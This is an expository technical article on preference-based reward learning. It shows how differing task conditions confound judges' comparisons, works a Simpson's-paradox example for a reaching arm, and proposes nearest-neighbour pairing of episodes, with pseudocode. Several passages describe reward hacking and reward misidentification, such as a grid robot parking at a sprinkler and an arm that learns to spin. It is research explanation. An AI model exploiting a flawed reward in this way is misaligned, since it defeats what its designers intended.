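# Nearest-neighbour selection of comparison pairs in preference-based reward learning

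## Learning a reward from comparisons between episodes

Preference-based reward learning trains an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, from judgments about which of two samples of its behaviour is better. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, but for some tasks nobody knows how to write that rule well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People can usually recognise a well-scrambled egg, so the designer shows a judge two recordings, asks which is better,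 and repeats this several hundred or several thousand times. The designer then fits a function that accounts for the answers and uses it as the reward.

When the two recordings come from different circumstances, such as one robot having an easy job and the other a hard one, the judge's answer may depend more on the jobs than on how well the robots did them. Nearest-neighbour selection of comparison pairs is meant to reduce this problem by pairing recordings of similar jobs.

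### The reaching arm

One example is *Reacher*, a standard practice environment from the Gymnasium software library, in which the agent controls a simulated robot arm that has two joints and moves in a plane. At the start of each episode, a target appears at a random position, and the agent has 50 time steps to bring the arm's fingertip close to it. The agent's actions are the torques it applies at the two joints.

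At every step the agent receives an *observation*, here a list of ten numbers: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the speeds at which the joints turn, the target's coordinates, and the offset between fingertip and target. The *observation space* is the set of all such lists. Each observation is a point in that space, so we can measure the distance between any two, which nearest-neighbour selection requires. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions over one episode, and a *segment* is a short clip from it. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions.

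*Task conditions* are whatever is fixed before the agent acts. For the arm, the main one is the target's position, since the joints always start within a tenth of a radian of the same pose. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run at a commanded velocity over flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The commanded velocity and the terrain are both task conditions for that robot.

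A *preference label* is a judge's answer about which trajectory or segment is better. In Christiano and colleagues' study, human raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The judge can also be a large language model. Chen and colleagues had one rank trajectories separately for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness, asked it each question several times, and kept the majority answer.

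### From labels to scores

A label records only which of two things is better, whereas a policy in training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a score and assumes that the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference between their scores. A *reward model* is the function that supplies the scores, nowadays a neural network as a rule. For a trajectory it computes a reward at each step and adds these up to a total $r$. The probability that the judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is then

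$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

For example, the reaching arm's handwritten reward deducts the distance in metres between fingertip and target at each step (and a little more for large torques, which we can ignore). Suppose the fingertip stays 10 centimetres from the target on average in episode A, and 14 centimetres in episode B. Over 50 steps, A totals −5 and B totals −7. The difference is 2, so a judge who fits the model prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this probability (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so totals of 105 and 103 would give the same result.

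In training, the designer has the labels and lacks the scores. An optimiser adjusts the reward model so as to minimise a loss, which is the sum over all labelled pairs of

$$-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

For the pair above, the loss is 0.13 if the judge chose A and 2.13 if the judge chose B. A surprising label therefore changes the reward model much more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues split a tie evenly between the two outcomes and discarded the pairs that raters couldn't compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

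What the reward model can learn from a pair depends on how the two items differ. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it reduces to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two items. Features that are the same in both items cancel, and any that differ could explain the label. In chatbot training, much cancels because raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward would not change the fit. When two reaching episodes have different targets, the target's position does not cancel, so it could explain the label, as could any difference in what the arm did.

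### From scores to behaviour

A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward predicted by the reward model. Christiano and colleagues train the policy and collect labels at the same time. The policy produces trajectories, raters compare segments from them, and the new labels update the reward model while the policy continues training. Chen and colleagues run a similar loop, with the learned reward as the only reward. If the reward model gives credit for the wrong behaviour, the policy learns to do it as much as possible.

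*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a small example. A robot on a grid should visit every square that holds tomatoes, but a flawed reward function also gives it reward for being at the sprinkler. The best policy under that function is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there.

The same thing can happen with a reward learned from comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward model for the same reaching arm to about 52,000 preferences. It predicted the preferred trajectory with 96.6% accuracy on pairs not used in training. However, the policy they then trained on it folds the arm and spins. This policy succeeded in 10% of trials, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward gave the spinning policy a score of 45.0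 and the other policy 3.4.

Part of the explanation is that the reward model's inputs included joint angles and joint speeds, which have no bearing on the true reward in this task. When Tien and colleagues removed such features, the policy improved drastically. The labels came straight from the true reward function, so they contained no errors of judgement. The experiment is therefore evidence that accidental correlations in the data can affect the policy's behaviour, and that a good test score does little to rule this out. It doesn't show how much harm comes from asking a judge to compare episodes with different targets.

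### How the two episodes came to start differently

In an early paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) avoided the problem by defining a query as a pair of short trajectories "originating from a common state". To produce such pairs, they assumed a strong simulator that could return a trajectory for any starting state, policy and length. The learner drew a starting state from a distribution of plausible ones and ran two candidate policies from it. The expert preferred whichever trajectory was closer to what a target policy would have done from the same start. Both trajectories were therefore judged by the same standard, and any difference between them came from the policies or from chance in the dynamics.

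Wilson and colleagues' method differs from later practice by inferring the target policy directly, without a reward model, and by turning differences into probabilities with the normal curve instead of the logistic curve used in Bradley–Terry. The experts were programs, and the learner found the target policy in all four test problems. In one of these, balancing a bicycle, most starting states lead to a spiral that no policy can correct, so good and bad policies look alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore drew starting states only from near the balanced position.

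Christiano and colleagues built on this design five years later and dropped the simulator assumption. Their state spaces had many more dimensions, where a state picked at random is usually one the robot could never reach and sensible behaviour occupies only a small part of the space. So they cut segments from whatever trajectories the policy had produced. These segments generally begin from different states, which they write "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons", though they say their algorithm overcomes this difficulty.

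Final performance gives decent evidence that learning can succeed when the episodes being compared start differently. With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, including the reaching arm, for which one of the researchers provided the labels. Six ablations tested which components of the system mattered, but none compared pairs with a common start to pairs without one. It is therefore unknown how many extra labels the differing starts required, or how many errors a better choice of pairs would have prevented.

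"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained several reward models at once, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of segments as it needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. It did not consider how similar the two segments in a pair were.

The raters had to correct for some of the agent's circumstances themselves. The instructions for Atari games told them not to worry about how the agent got into its situation, and to disregard extra lives or a more advanced level. For the reaching arm, the instructions said only that the green dot on the arm should be as close as possible to the red dot. A clip can meet that standard without any skill from the arm if the red dot happens to lie beside the fingertip.

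### Confounding and matching

Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio*, a guide to the analysis of health surveys, defines a confounder as a third variable that is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome but is not an intermediate step between them. Here the supposed cause is the arm's behaviour, and the outcome is the preference label. The target's position affects the label because a target near the fingertip makes the arm look good. It is also associated with the behaviour, because the arm swings its joints more when it has farther to reach. It is not an intermediate step, because the target was in place before the arm moved. A reward model trained on such labels may learn to reward small joint movements in themselves.

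Placing the target at random does not solve this problem, because the policy's behaviour still depends on where the target is. Randomisation works in a medical trial because it is applied to the treatment itself, which makes the treatment independent of the patient's circumstances. In the reaching task, only the circumstances are randomised, so they remain linked to the behaviour.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same structure in chatbot data. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like jargon. A reward model trained without information about who is asking can learn to score technical answers higher for everyone, even though the preference comes from the experts. The confounder in their example is the person asking, rather than the target as it is here.

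*Matching* is an old way to deal with confounding by comparing only cases that are alike on the factors that would otherwise distort the comparison. *Health status among greenhouse workers exposed to different levels of pesticides*, which uses a form of it, lists statistics, medicine, public health, economics and sociology among the fields where it is common. To find out whether a pesticide does harm, one might compare a heavily exposed worker with a lightly exposed one of the same age and habits. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each treated person in turn with the most similar untreated person. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* describes a stricter variant, which pairs two people only if the difference between them is within a preset maximum. Statisticians call that maximum a caliper, but for trajectories *distance limit* is plainer.

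*Counterfactual Transport Flows for Offline Conservative Trajectory Refinement* (2026) does something similar with recorded behaviour. It pairs a trajectory with the nearest one that achieved a clearly better result, provided that it lies within a fixed distance. It measures distance in a latent space that encodes whole trajectories, and it takes preferences from measured results instead of a judge. The pairs are meaningful only if, as the paper explicitly assumes, results within a neighbourhood differ mainly because of the decisions taken and not because of unrecorded variation.

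When used to choose comparisons for a judge, nearest-neighbour pairing matches each recorded trajectory with the closest other one in observation space, within a distance limit if the designer sets one. This makes the judge's preference more likely to reflect what the arm did rather than where the target was.

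## How a difference in goals changes the learned reward

When two reaching episodes have different targets, the judge's preference depends on both how the arm moved and where the targets were. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can write these two influences separately and derive what a reward model learns when it receives only one of them as input.

### Splitting the log-odds

Let $q$ be the quality of the behaviour in an episode, and let $g(c)$ be whatever the task conditions $c$ add to the judge's score or take away from it. If the score is simply the sum of the two, the log-odds of preferring A to B are

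$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \underbrace{q(A)-q(B)}_{\text{behaviour}} + \underbrace{g(c_A)-g(c_B)}_{\text{task conditions}}$$

The designer wants the reward model to reproduce the behaviour term. The conditions term is zero when both episodes have the same conditions, but otherwise it influences the label just as the behaviour term does.

The rating instructions explain $g$ for the reaching arm. Christiano and colleagues also told their raters that a clip in which the arm is near the target for part of the time and far from it for part of the time is worse than one in which it stays at an intermediate distance throughout. However well an arm moves, it has to spend some time far from a distant target, so it can be rated below an arm that stays at an intermediate distance from its own target and never reaches it.

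Now suppose the reward model receives a description of the behaviour $b$, such as the speeds of the joints, but not the target. Training pushes its predictions towards the judges' actual rate of preference for each kind of pair. That rate includes the effect of the conditions, and the model has only the behaviour to explain it with. Where the differences in score are small enough for the logistic curve to be nearly straight, the fitted reward is approximately

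$$\hat r(b) \approx q(b) + \mathbb{E}[\,g(c)\mid b\,] + \text{constant}$$

The learned score for a behaviour includes the average effect of the conditions in which that behaviour occurred. If this average is the same for every behaviour, it does no harm, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. But if smooth movements mostly occurred with difficult targets, the reward model gives smoothness a lower score because of the difficulty. One remedy is to give the model the goal as an input, though this has its own problems.

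Adding $q$ and $g$ is a simplification, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the corresponding assumption for chatbots rarely holds. In their example, the best summary is more concise than the best piece of creative writing, so the same cut may improve one and spoil the other. Likewise, a fast swing might suit a far target but overshoot a near one. If the judge compares only episodes with equal targets, each label is right for its own target, but a reward model that can't see the target still averages the labels for near and far targets. Matching therefore removes $g$ but not any dependence of $q$ on the conditions.

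### Smooth and jerky movement

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An arm bigger than the one in *Reacher* has targets either 1 metre or 3 metres away. The judge's utility is the quality of the movement, which is 1 if smooth and 0 if jerky, minus the target's distance in metres. If a smooth episode and a jerky one have the same target, the distance cancels, the log-odds of preferring the smooth episode are 1, and the judge prefers it 73% of the time.

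Suppose, however, that 80% of the smooth episodes had far targets and 80% of the jerky ones had near targets. This might happen if a long reach is mostly one sweeping movement and a short reach is mostly small corrections. We draw one smooth and one jerky episode at random and ask the judge which is better. There are four possible combinations of targets:

| Target in smooth episode | Target in jerky episode | Share of pairs | Log-odds for smooth | Judge prefers smooth |
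|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m | 64% | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |
| 3 m | 3 m | 16% | 1 | 73% |
| 1 m | 1 m | 16% | 1 | 73% |
| 1 m | 3 m | 4% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 95% |

Weighting each row by its share gives

$$0.64 \times 0.269 + 0.32 \times 0.731 + 0.04 \times 0.953 \approx 0.444$$

The judge prefers the smooth episode only 44% of the time, so the log-odds are about −0.22, which has the wrong sign. At any given distance the judge prefers smooth movement, yet smooth movement loses overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The approximation above gives nearly the same answer. The target is on average 2.6 metres away in smooth episodes and 1.4 metres away in jerky ones, and this difference subtracts 1.2 from smooth movement's advantage of 1, leaving −0.2.

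A reward model whose only input is the style of movement scores jerky episodes 0.22 higher than smooth ones. Pairs of episodes with the same style can't correct this, since the model gives both the same score whatever the label is. A policy trained on this reward learns to move jerkily towards every target, although the judge would prefer smooth movement by nearly three to one if the targets were equal.

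The usual check, testing on new pairs from the same pool, would not catch the error. On those pairs, a model that favours jerky movement agrees with the judge 56% of the time and a model that correctly favours smooth movement agrees 44% of the time, so a designer who picks the model with the better test score picks the wrong one. Testing on pairs with equal targets would expose the error, because the model that favours jerky movement is right on only 27% of them.

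The link between style and distance has to be fairly strong to reverse the sign. If both figures were 70% instead of 80%, the judge would prefer smooth movement 52% of the time. The sign would be right, but the log-odds would be only about 0.10, a tenth of the true value. The sign reverses when both figures reach just under 75%.

### Bias

The distortion in this example is systematic, so collecting more labels does not reduce it. With 1,000 labels on pairs that compare smooth with jerky movement, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either side of 44%, so the designer would conclude with some confidence that the judge dislikes smooth movement. Asking the same judge several times and keeping the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues did with their language model, does not help either. Repetition removes careless mistakes, but there are none here because every answer follows from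 the judge's utility and the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model.

What does help is a change in which episodes the judge compares, or in what the reward model knows about them.

### Noise

If the distance is independent of the style, the outcome is much milder, because the effect shrinks but keeps its sign. When half of the smooth episodes and half of the jerky ones have far targets, the four rows of the table are equally common. The judge then prefers the smooth episode 67% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.71.

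The estimate falls from 1 to 0.71 even without confounding because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. When the smooth arm's target is 2 metres nearer than its rival's, its chance of winning rises by 22 percentage points, from 73% to 95%. When the target is 2 metres farther away, the chance falls by 46 points, from 73% to 27%.

Medical statisticians call this effect noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* explains that even in a perfectly run randomised trial of any size, the odds ratio for a treatment changes when the statistician adjusts for a baseline characteristic that predicts the outcome. The adjusted odds ratio describes the effect among patients who share that characteristic, and the unadjusted one describes the effect in the whole population. *Effects of Omitting Non-confounding Predictors From General Relative-Risk Models for Binary Outcomes* adds that omitting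 such a characteristic from a logistic regression shrinks the estimated effects of the other variables but makes the estimates more precise. It still favours adjustment, particularly in moderate to large samples, where the bias matters more than the variance.

Making the reward too small by the same factor everywhere doesn't affect the policy, because the same behaviour still maximises it. The main drawback is that the designer needs more labels. To be equally sure that the judge prefers smooth movement, the designer needs roughly twice as many comparisons with random targets as with equal ones. If the far targets were 9 metres away instead of 3, the judge would prefer smooth movement 62% of the time and the designer would need about four times as many comparisons.

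The mild case requires a feature of the behaviour that is unrelated to the target, such as a tremor from a loose joint, but most of a reaching movement depends on the target.

### A judge who is unsure of the question

"Which is better?" is a reasonably clear question when both arms had the same target. When one target was harder, the judge might choose the arm with the better result or the arm that did better given the difficulty of its target, and the label doesn't show which standard the judge used.

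Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give both a mathematical form. A judge who goes by *partial return* prefers the segment that collects more reward. A judge who goes by *regret* prefers the segment whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones. If chance plays no part in what follows an action, low regret amounts to a high value of

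$$\text{reward collected} + V^*(\text{end}) - V^*(\text{start})$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could collect from state $s$ onwards. Subtracting $V^*(\text{start})$ works like a handicap in golf, since an agent that began in a good position has to achieve more to earn the same score.

In the smooth-and-jerky example, a perfect arm with a target at distance $d$ scores $1 - d$. A smooth arm matches that score and a jerky arm scores 1 lower, wherever the target is. Even in badly mismatched pairs, a judge who goes by regret therefore prefers smooth movement 73% of the time, while a judge who goes by results prefers it 44% of the time. If half the labels come from each kind of judge, smooth movement is preferred 59% of the time, and the reward model has no information about which labels came from which kind.

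Some evidence suggests that people make the allowance unprompted. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that regret fitted these preferences better than partial return did. In their own experiments with a similar van, people's preferences were also closer to regret when nobody had steered them.

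Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three wordings of the preference question on groups of nine people each. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had better immediate outcomes, and the third which path reflected better decision-making. Asking about outcomes shifted the answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making shifted them towards regret, but not significantly. Both rewordings led to learned rewards that produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the neutral question did, provided that the reward model assumed people were judging by the matching criterion, partial return or regret. In their formulation, the two segments in a pair have the same starting state, so $V^*(\text{start})$ cancels. I expect wording to matter more when the starting states differ, but the experiment doesn't test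 this.

These participants had also played the game and learned its rewards, so they knew how hard each position was. A rater with a two-second clip of a robot may have little idea how hard the robot's situation was. School examiners face a similar task when they compare scripts written for different exam papers. *Does comparative judgement of scripts*, from Cambridge Assessment, reports a recurring concern that examiners can't adequately allow for each exam paper's difficulty, but also notes that their decisions tend to agree reasonably well with the marks.

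Designers can narrow the question with a written rule. Chen and colleagues told their language model to weight how well a robot tracked its commanded forward and sideways speed three times as heavily as its turning, and to consider the gait only when both robots already followed their commands closely. The rule specifies what to judge, but not how much allowance to make for a robot that had a faster command or rougher ground. *SPLASH!* (2025), which learns rewards for long tasks with several stages, avoids some of the difficulty by comparing whole trajectories, on the grounds that comparing clips of different subtasks is illogical.

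The learned reward also depends on how the designer treats pairs the judge can't decide between. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, lets crowdworkers mark such pairs as equal, whereas Christiano and colleagues discarded them. Suppose the judge in our example refuses to choose whenever the targets differ, which happens in 68% of pairs. If the designer records each refusal as a tie and splits it evenly, smooth movement wins 57% of the time. If the designer discards the refusals, it wins 73% of the remaining pairs, which is the correct figure. The judge's refusals in effect select the pairs with matching targets, but about two-thirds of the questions yield no usable comparison.

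### Evidence from causal confusion

All of this follows from the assumed utility and doesn't show how badly real reward models go wrong. Tien and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence in 2022. Earlier reports were anecdotes of learned rewards with unintended results in Atari games, simple robot navigation and language model training. Tien and colleagues use the term *causal confusion* for a reward model that relies on features which merely accompany good behaviour.

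The researchers started with an expert policy trained on the true reward and recorded it while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, so the trajectories varied widely in quality. They formed every possible pair from 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, giving 780, 7,140 or 52,326 preferences, and used the true reward function to pick the preferred trajectory in each pair. They tested the fitted reward model on 1,770 pairs from a separate set of trajectories, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

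The three main tasks were the reaching arm, a robot that feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Task | Preferences | Test accuracy of reward model | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
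| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More preferences helped considerably in the feeding task but hardly at all in the other two. For the reaching arm, the largest set produced the policy with the worst true reward (−42.7, against −13.3 with the smallest set), although it succeeded slightly more often. However, in a simulated running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger sets of preferences produced a roughly correct reward model.

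#### Distractor features

Tien and colleagues call inputs *distractors* if they have no direct effect on the true reward. For the reaching arm, these were the target's coordinates and the joint angles and speeds, which made up eight of the thirteen inputs. As the researchers removed them a few at a time, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

The arm learned to spin because the reward model gave joint speed a slight positive weight. It did so because states with high joint speeds had slightly higher reward than others in the training data, and the weight barely reduced accuracy on that data. But a policy can spin the arm far faster than anything in the data, and at such speeds even a slight weight outweighs the reward for reaching the target. A learned preference of 0.22 for jerkiness could do similar damage if the reward model scored jerkiness on a continuous scale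 and the policy learned to move extremely jerkily.

Removing distractors didn't solve the feeding task, because the model misused a relevant feature. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a small distance. As a result, the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The robot failed at the scratching task even without distractors and with perfect labels. Its performance improved drastically only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether it had scratched the itch.

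#### Imperfect labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect judges. One followed the Bradley–Terry model and so occasionally chose the worse trajectory. Fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong, and the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, yet the resulting policy was far worse. Increasing the number of noisy labels appeared to make the policy even worse, and noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone. Random differences in task conditions also add noise to the labels, so they may do more harm than the need for extra labels suggests, at least when the reward model can learn from misleading features.

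Their experiment with hidden causes comes closest to a reward model without access to the task conditions. They withheld the food's location, although the preferences depended on it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of trials, against 97% in the same set of runs when the reward model was given the food's location. The reward model put extra weight on the relevant features still in its input, and also gave weight to joint angles and actions that had no bearing on the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without the food's location, so the task was still feasible.

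#### How this differs from differing goals

The confounders in this study were distractor features, however, and the researchers did not set out to study differing goals. *Reacher* places its targets at random, so most pairs probably mixed targets, but the researchers did not compare a reward model trained on same-target pairs with one trained on mixed pairs. The input also included the offset between fingertip and target, through which the target's position affects the true reward, so a model with the right weights could have explained the labels. In the smooth-and-jerky example, no such weights exist because the model's input does not include the distance. The input in the hidden-cause experiment likewise left out the food, but where the food ends up depends on the robot's behaviour, whereas a task condition is fixed before the robot moves.

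The two studies also differed in when they collected labels. Tien and colleagues fixed their preferences before training the policy. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for labels as the policy changed, so a rater would have seen the arm start to spin and could have marked it down. This may be part of why Christiano and colleagues did well on the same task. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting data interactively as one way to help a learner tell causes from correlates.

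### What later experiments added

Later experiments confirm the basic finding with other features. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a standard reward model on good and bad pushes with different background colours. When they swapped the colours, the model's accuracy fell to 23%, well below chance.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a benchmark that includes six grid tasks. In one, an agent must get past a row of lava to a goal square. In training there is a 90% chance that the square is in its usual place, so a reward model can learn to reward the place instead of the goal. In testing the square can be elsewhere. The policy's average return was 3.5 with ordinary preference learning, 3.6 and 4.7 with two established ways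 of choosing informative comparisons, and 7.2 with the researchers' own method, which arranges all the compared episodes in a single ranking. With five runs per method, the researchers describe the statistical evidence across the benchmark as not particularly strong. The reward confusion in this task comes from goals that vary too little, so pairing episodes with the same goal would not fix it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the strength of the confounding in a set of chatbot conversations where some raters judge how helpful an answer is and others how harmless it is. The two groups also write different kinds of prompt. The researchers changed how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time, which removes the link, to always. They then tested the reward models on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness rater with a prompt designed to elicit harm. Accuracy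 on those cases fell as the link in training got stronger. When objective and prompt type always matched in training, accuracy was just below 55% for all three model designs, even though each model received the rater's objective.

A designer who wants to separate behaviour from goals faces the same limit. If every smooth episode had a far target and every jerky one a near target, the recordings would contain no smooth and jerky episodes with equal targets to match.

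## The pairing procedure step by step

Unless behaviour and goals are perfectly correlated, a large set of recordings contains both smooth and jerky reaches to nearly the same target. The designer can find these before asking the judge anything, because the search uses only the task conditions, not an assessment of how the arm moved.

### The algorithm

The designer first writes the task conditions of each recorded trajectory as a list of numbers, such as the target's distance and direction. The list leaves out readings from later in the episode, such as the fingertip's final position, because they partly reflect the arm's behaviour. Pairing on them would remove some of the differences the judge is supposed to assess.

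Metres and degrees need a common scale before they can be combined into a single distance. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (Che, Meng and Miratrix, 2024), a paper on estimating treatment effects without a randomised trial, divides each variable by the largest acceptable difference in it. If a designer accepts differences of up to 0.3 metres and 20 degrees, two targets that differ by 0.15 metres and 16 degrees differ by 0.5 and 0.8 after scaling. The paper generally uses the largest scaled difference as the distance, here 0.8, so a pair with a distance of 1 or less is acceptable on every variable.

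The rest of the procedure looks like this:

```
given: trajectories 1..N, acceptable gaps w, a distance limit,
       a budget of m labels

for each trajectory i:
    c[i] = task conditions of i, read before its first action
    c[i] = c[i] / w                  # one scale for all conditions

candidates = all pairs (i, j) with distance(c[i], c[j]) <= limit
sort candidates from closest to farthest

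pairs = empty list
for (i, j) in candidates:
    if neither i nor j is in a pair yet:
        add (i, j) to pairs

check the balance of conditions across the pairs
if it is poor: change w or the limit and start again

if there are more than m pairs: keep m of them at random
for (i, j) in pairs:
    show i and j to the judge in random order
    record the preference label

fit the reward model by minimising
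    the sum over pairs of -log P(preferred beats rejected)
```

Only the choice of questions is new here. The reward model and its loss are the same as with random pairs.

The designer checks balance before the judge sees any pairs, for the same reason that statisticians separate the design of a matched study from its analysis. The designer has no labels yet, so redoing the pairing wastes none of the judge's time and can't steer the answers. If there are more pairs than the budget allows, selecting pairs at random is safer than selecting the closest ones, because the closest pairs tend to come from the most common conditions and the judge would see few pairs from the rest.

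### Six reaching episodes

Suppose a designer has six recordings of the larger arm from the smooth-and-jerky example and matches them on the target's distance alone, with a limit of 0.3 metres.

| Episode | Target distance | Nearest neighbour | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | B | 0.1 m | pairs with B |
| B | 0.3 m | A | 0.1 m | pairs with A |
| C | 0.9 m | D | 0.1 m | pairs with D |
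| D | 1.0 m | C | 0.1 m | pairs with C |
| E | 1.9 m | F | 0.7 m | stays unpaired |
| F | 2.6 m | E | 0.7 m | stays unpaired |

Six episodes can form 15 pairs, and only these two fall within the limit. If the designer drew a pair at random, its targets would differ by 1.13 metres on average.

The distance limit is necessary because every episode has a nearest neighbour, however far away it is. *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (Goal-SAGAIL) for Multi-goal Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2025) faces this problem in training robot arms from expert demonstrations. When the robot succeeds at a new goal, the method finds the expert episode closest in difficulty and compares the two episodes' rewards. But expert demonstrations often cluster around easy goals, so even the closest one may be very different, which makes the comparison less meaningful.

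Raising the limit to 0.7 metres would add E and F as a third pair, whose targets differ by seven times as much as those in the other two pairs.

### Greedy and optimal pairing

The algorithm above is greedy: it accepts the closest remaining pair each time and never reconsiders. This can leave poor partners for the episodes that remain. Take four episodes with targets at 0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0 metres and no distance limit. There are three ways to divide them into pairs:

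| Pairs | Gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 with 1.8, 0 with 3.0 | 0.8 + 3.0 | 3.8 m |
| 0 with 1.0, 1.8 with 3.0 | 1.0 + 1.2 | 2.2 m |
| 0 with 1.8, 1.0 with 3.0 | 1.8 + 2.0 | 3.8 m |

The greedy algorithm takes the pair with the 0.8-metre gap first, which leaves the two extremes to be paired with each other. The total is 3.8 metres, and neither of the other two pairings has a larger total. An optimal algorithm minimises the total, so it chooses the pairing in the second row.

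With a distance limit, the greedy algorithm can lose pairs instead of forming distant ones. If the limit were 1.2 metres, it would drop the extremes instead of pairing them, and so keep one pair where the optimal algorithm keeps two.

With only one condition and no limit, sorting the episodes and pairing them off in order gives the optimum. Several conditions require an optimisation method. The usual medical methods don't fit, because they pair a treated person with an untreated one, whereas any trajectory may pair with any other. Statisticians call matching without two separate groups *non-bipartite*. When a treatment comes in many doses, they use it to pair people with similar characteristics but different doses, as *Bias Mitigation in Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Treatments* (2024) explains. *A Non-Bipartite Matching Framework for Difference-in-Differences with General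 Treatment Types* (2025) uses an algorithm that Derigs published in 1988 to find the best division into pairs. It also adds a penalty for pairs whose treatments differ too little, which for trajectories would mean pairs whose behaviour is too alike.

The best set of pairs also depends on how many the designer wants. A *Comment* (2009) on pair matching in randomised experiments gives a method for choosing the best *m* pairs from *N* units. It adds *N* − 2*m* imaginary units, called artificial sinks, which are at distance zero from every real unit and extremely far from each other. The optimal algorithm then matches each sink with a real unit, favouring units that are hard to match closely, and the remaining real units form the *m* pairs. To choose one pair from the four episodes above, two sinks would be matched with the targets at 0 and 3.0 metres. This leaves the pair that the greedy algorithm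 chooses first, so that choice is right if the designer can collect only one label.

A pairing with a small total distance can still include one very bad pair. *Generalized full matching and extrapolation of the results* (2017) instead minimises the largest distance within any group. In the example, this also selects the second row, where the largest gap is 1.2 metres, compared with 3.0 and 2.0 in the other rows. For preference labels, a distance limit already caps the worst gap, so optimal pairing mainly helps by keeping more episodes.

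### Using an episode more than once

So far each episode has appeared in at most one pair. If the designer instead pairs each episode with its nearest neighbour, even when that neighbour is already in another pair, the four targets give three different pairs: 0 with 1.0, 1.0 with 1.8, and 1.8 with 3.0. Every episode is now in a pair, and the average gap is 1.0 metre, slightly less than the 1.1 metres of the best division into separate pairs, but the two middle episodes each appear twice.

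Statisticians call reusing an item in several pairs "matching with replacement." Che and colleagues allow it but adjust their margins of error, because two results that share a person aren't independent. Labels that share an episode aren't independent either. If the arm's motor stuttered in one recording, every comparison involving that recording may reflect the stutter, and ten such labels contain less information than ten labels on twenty separate episodes.

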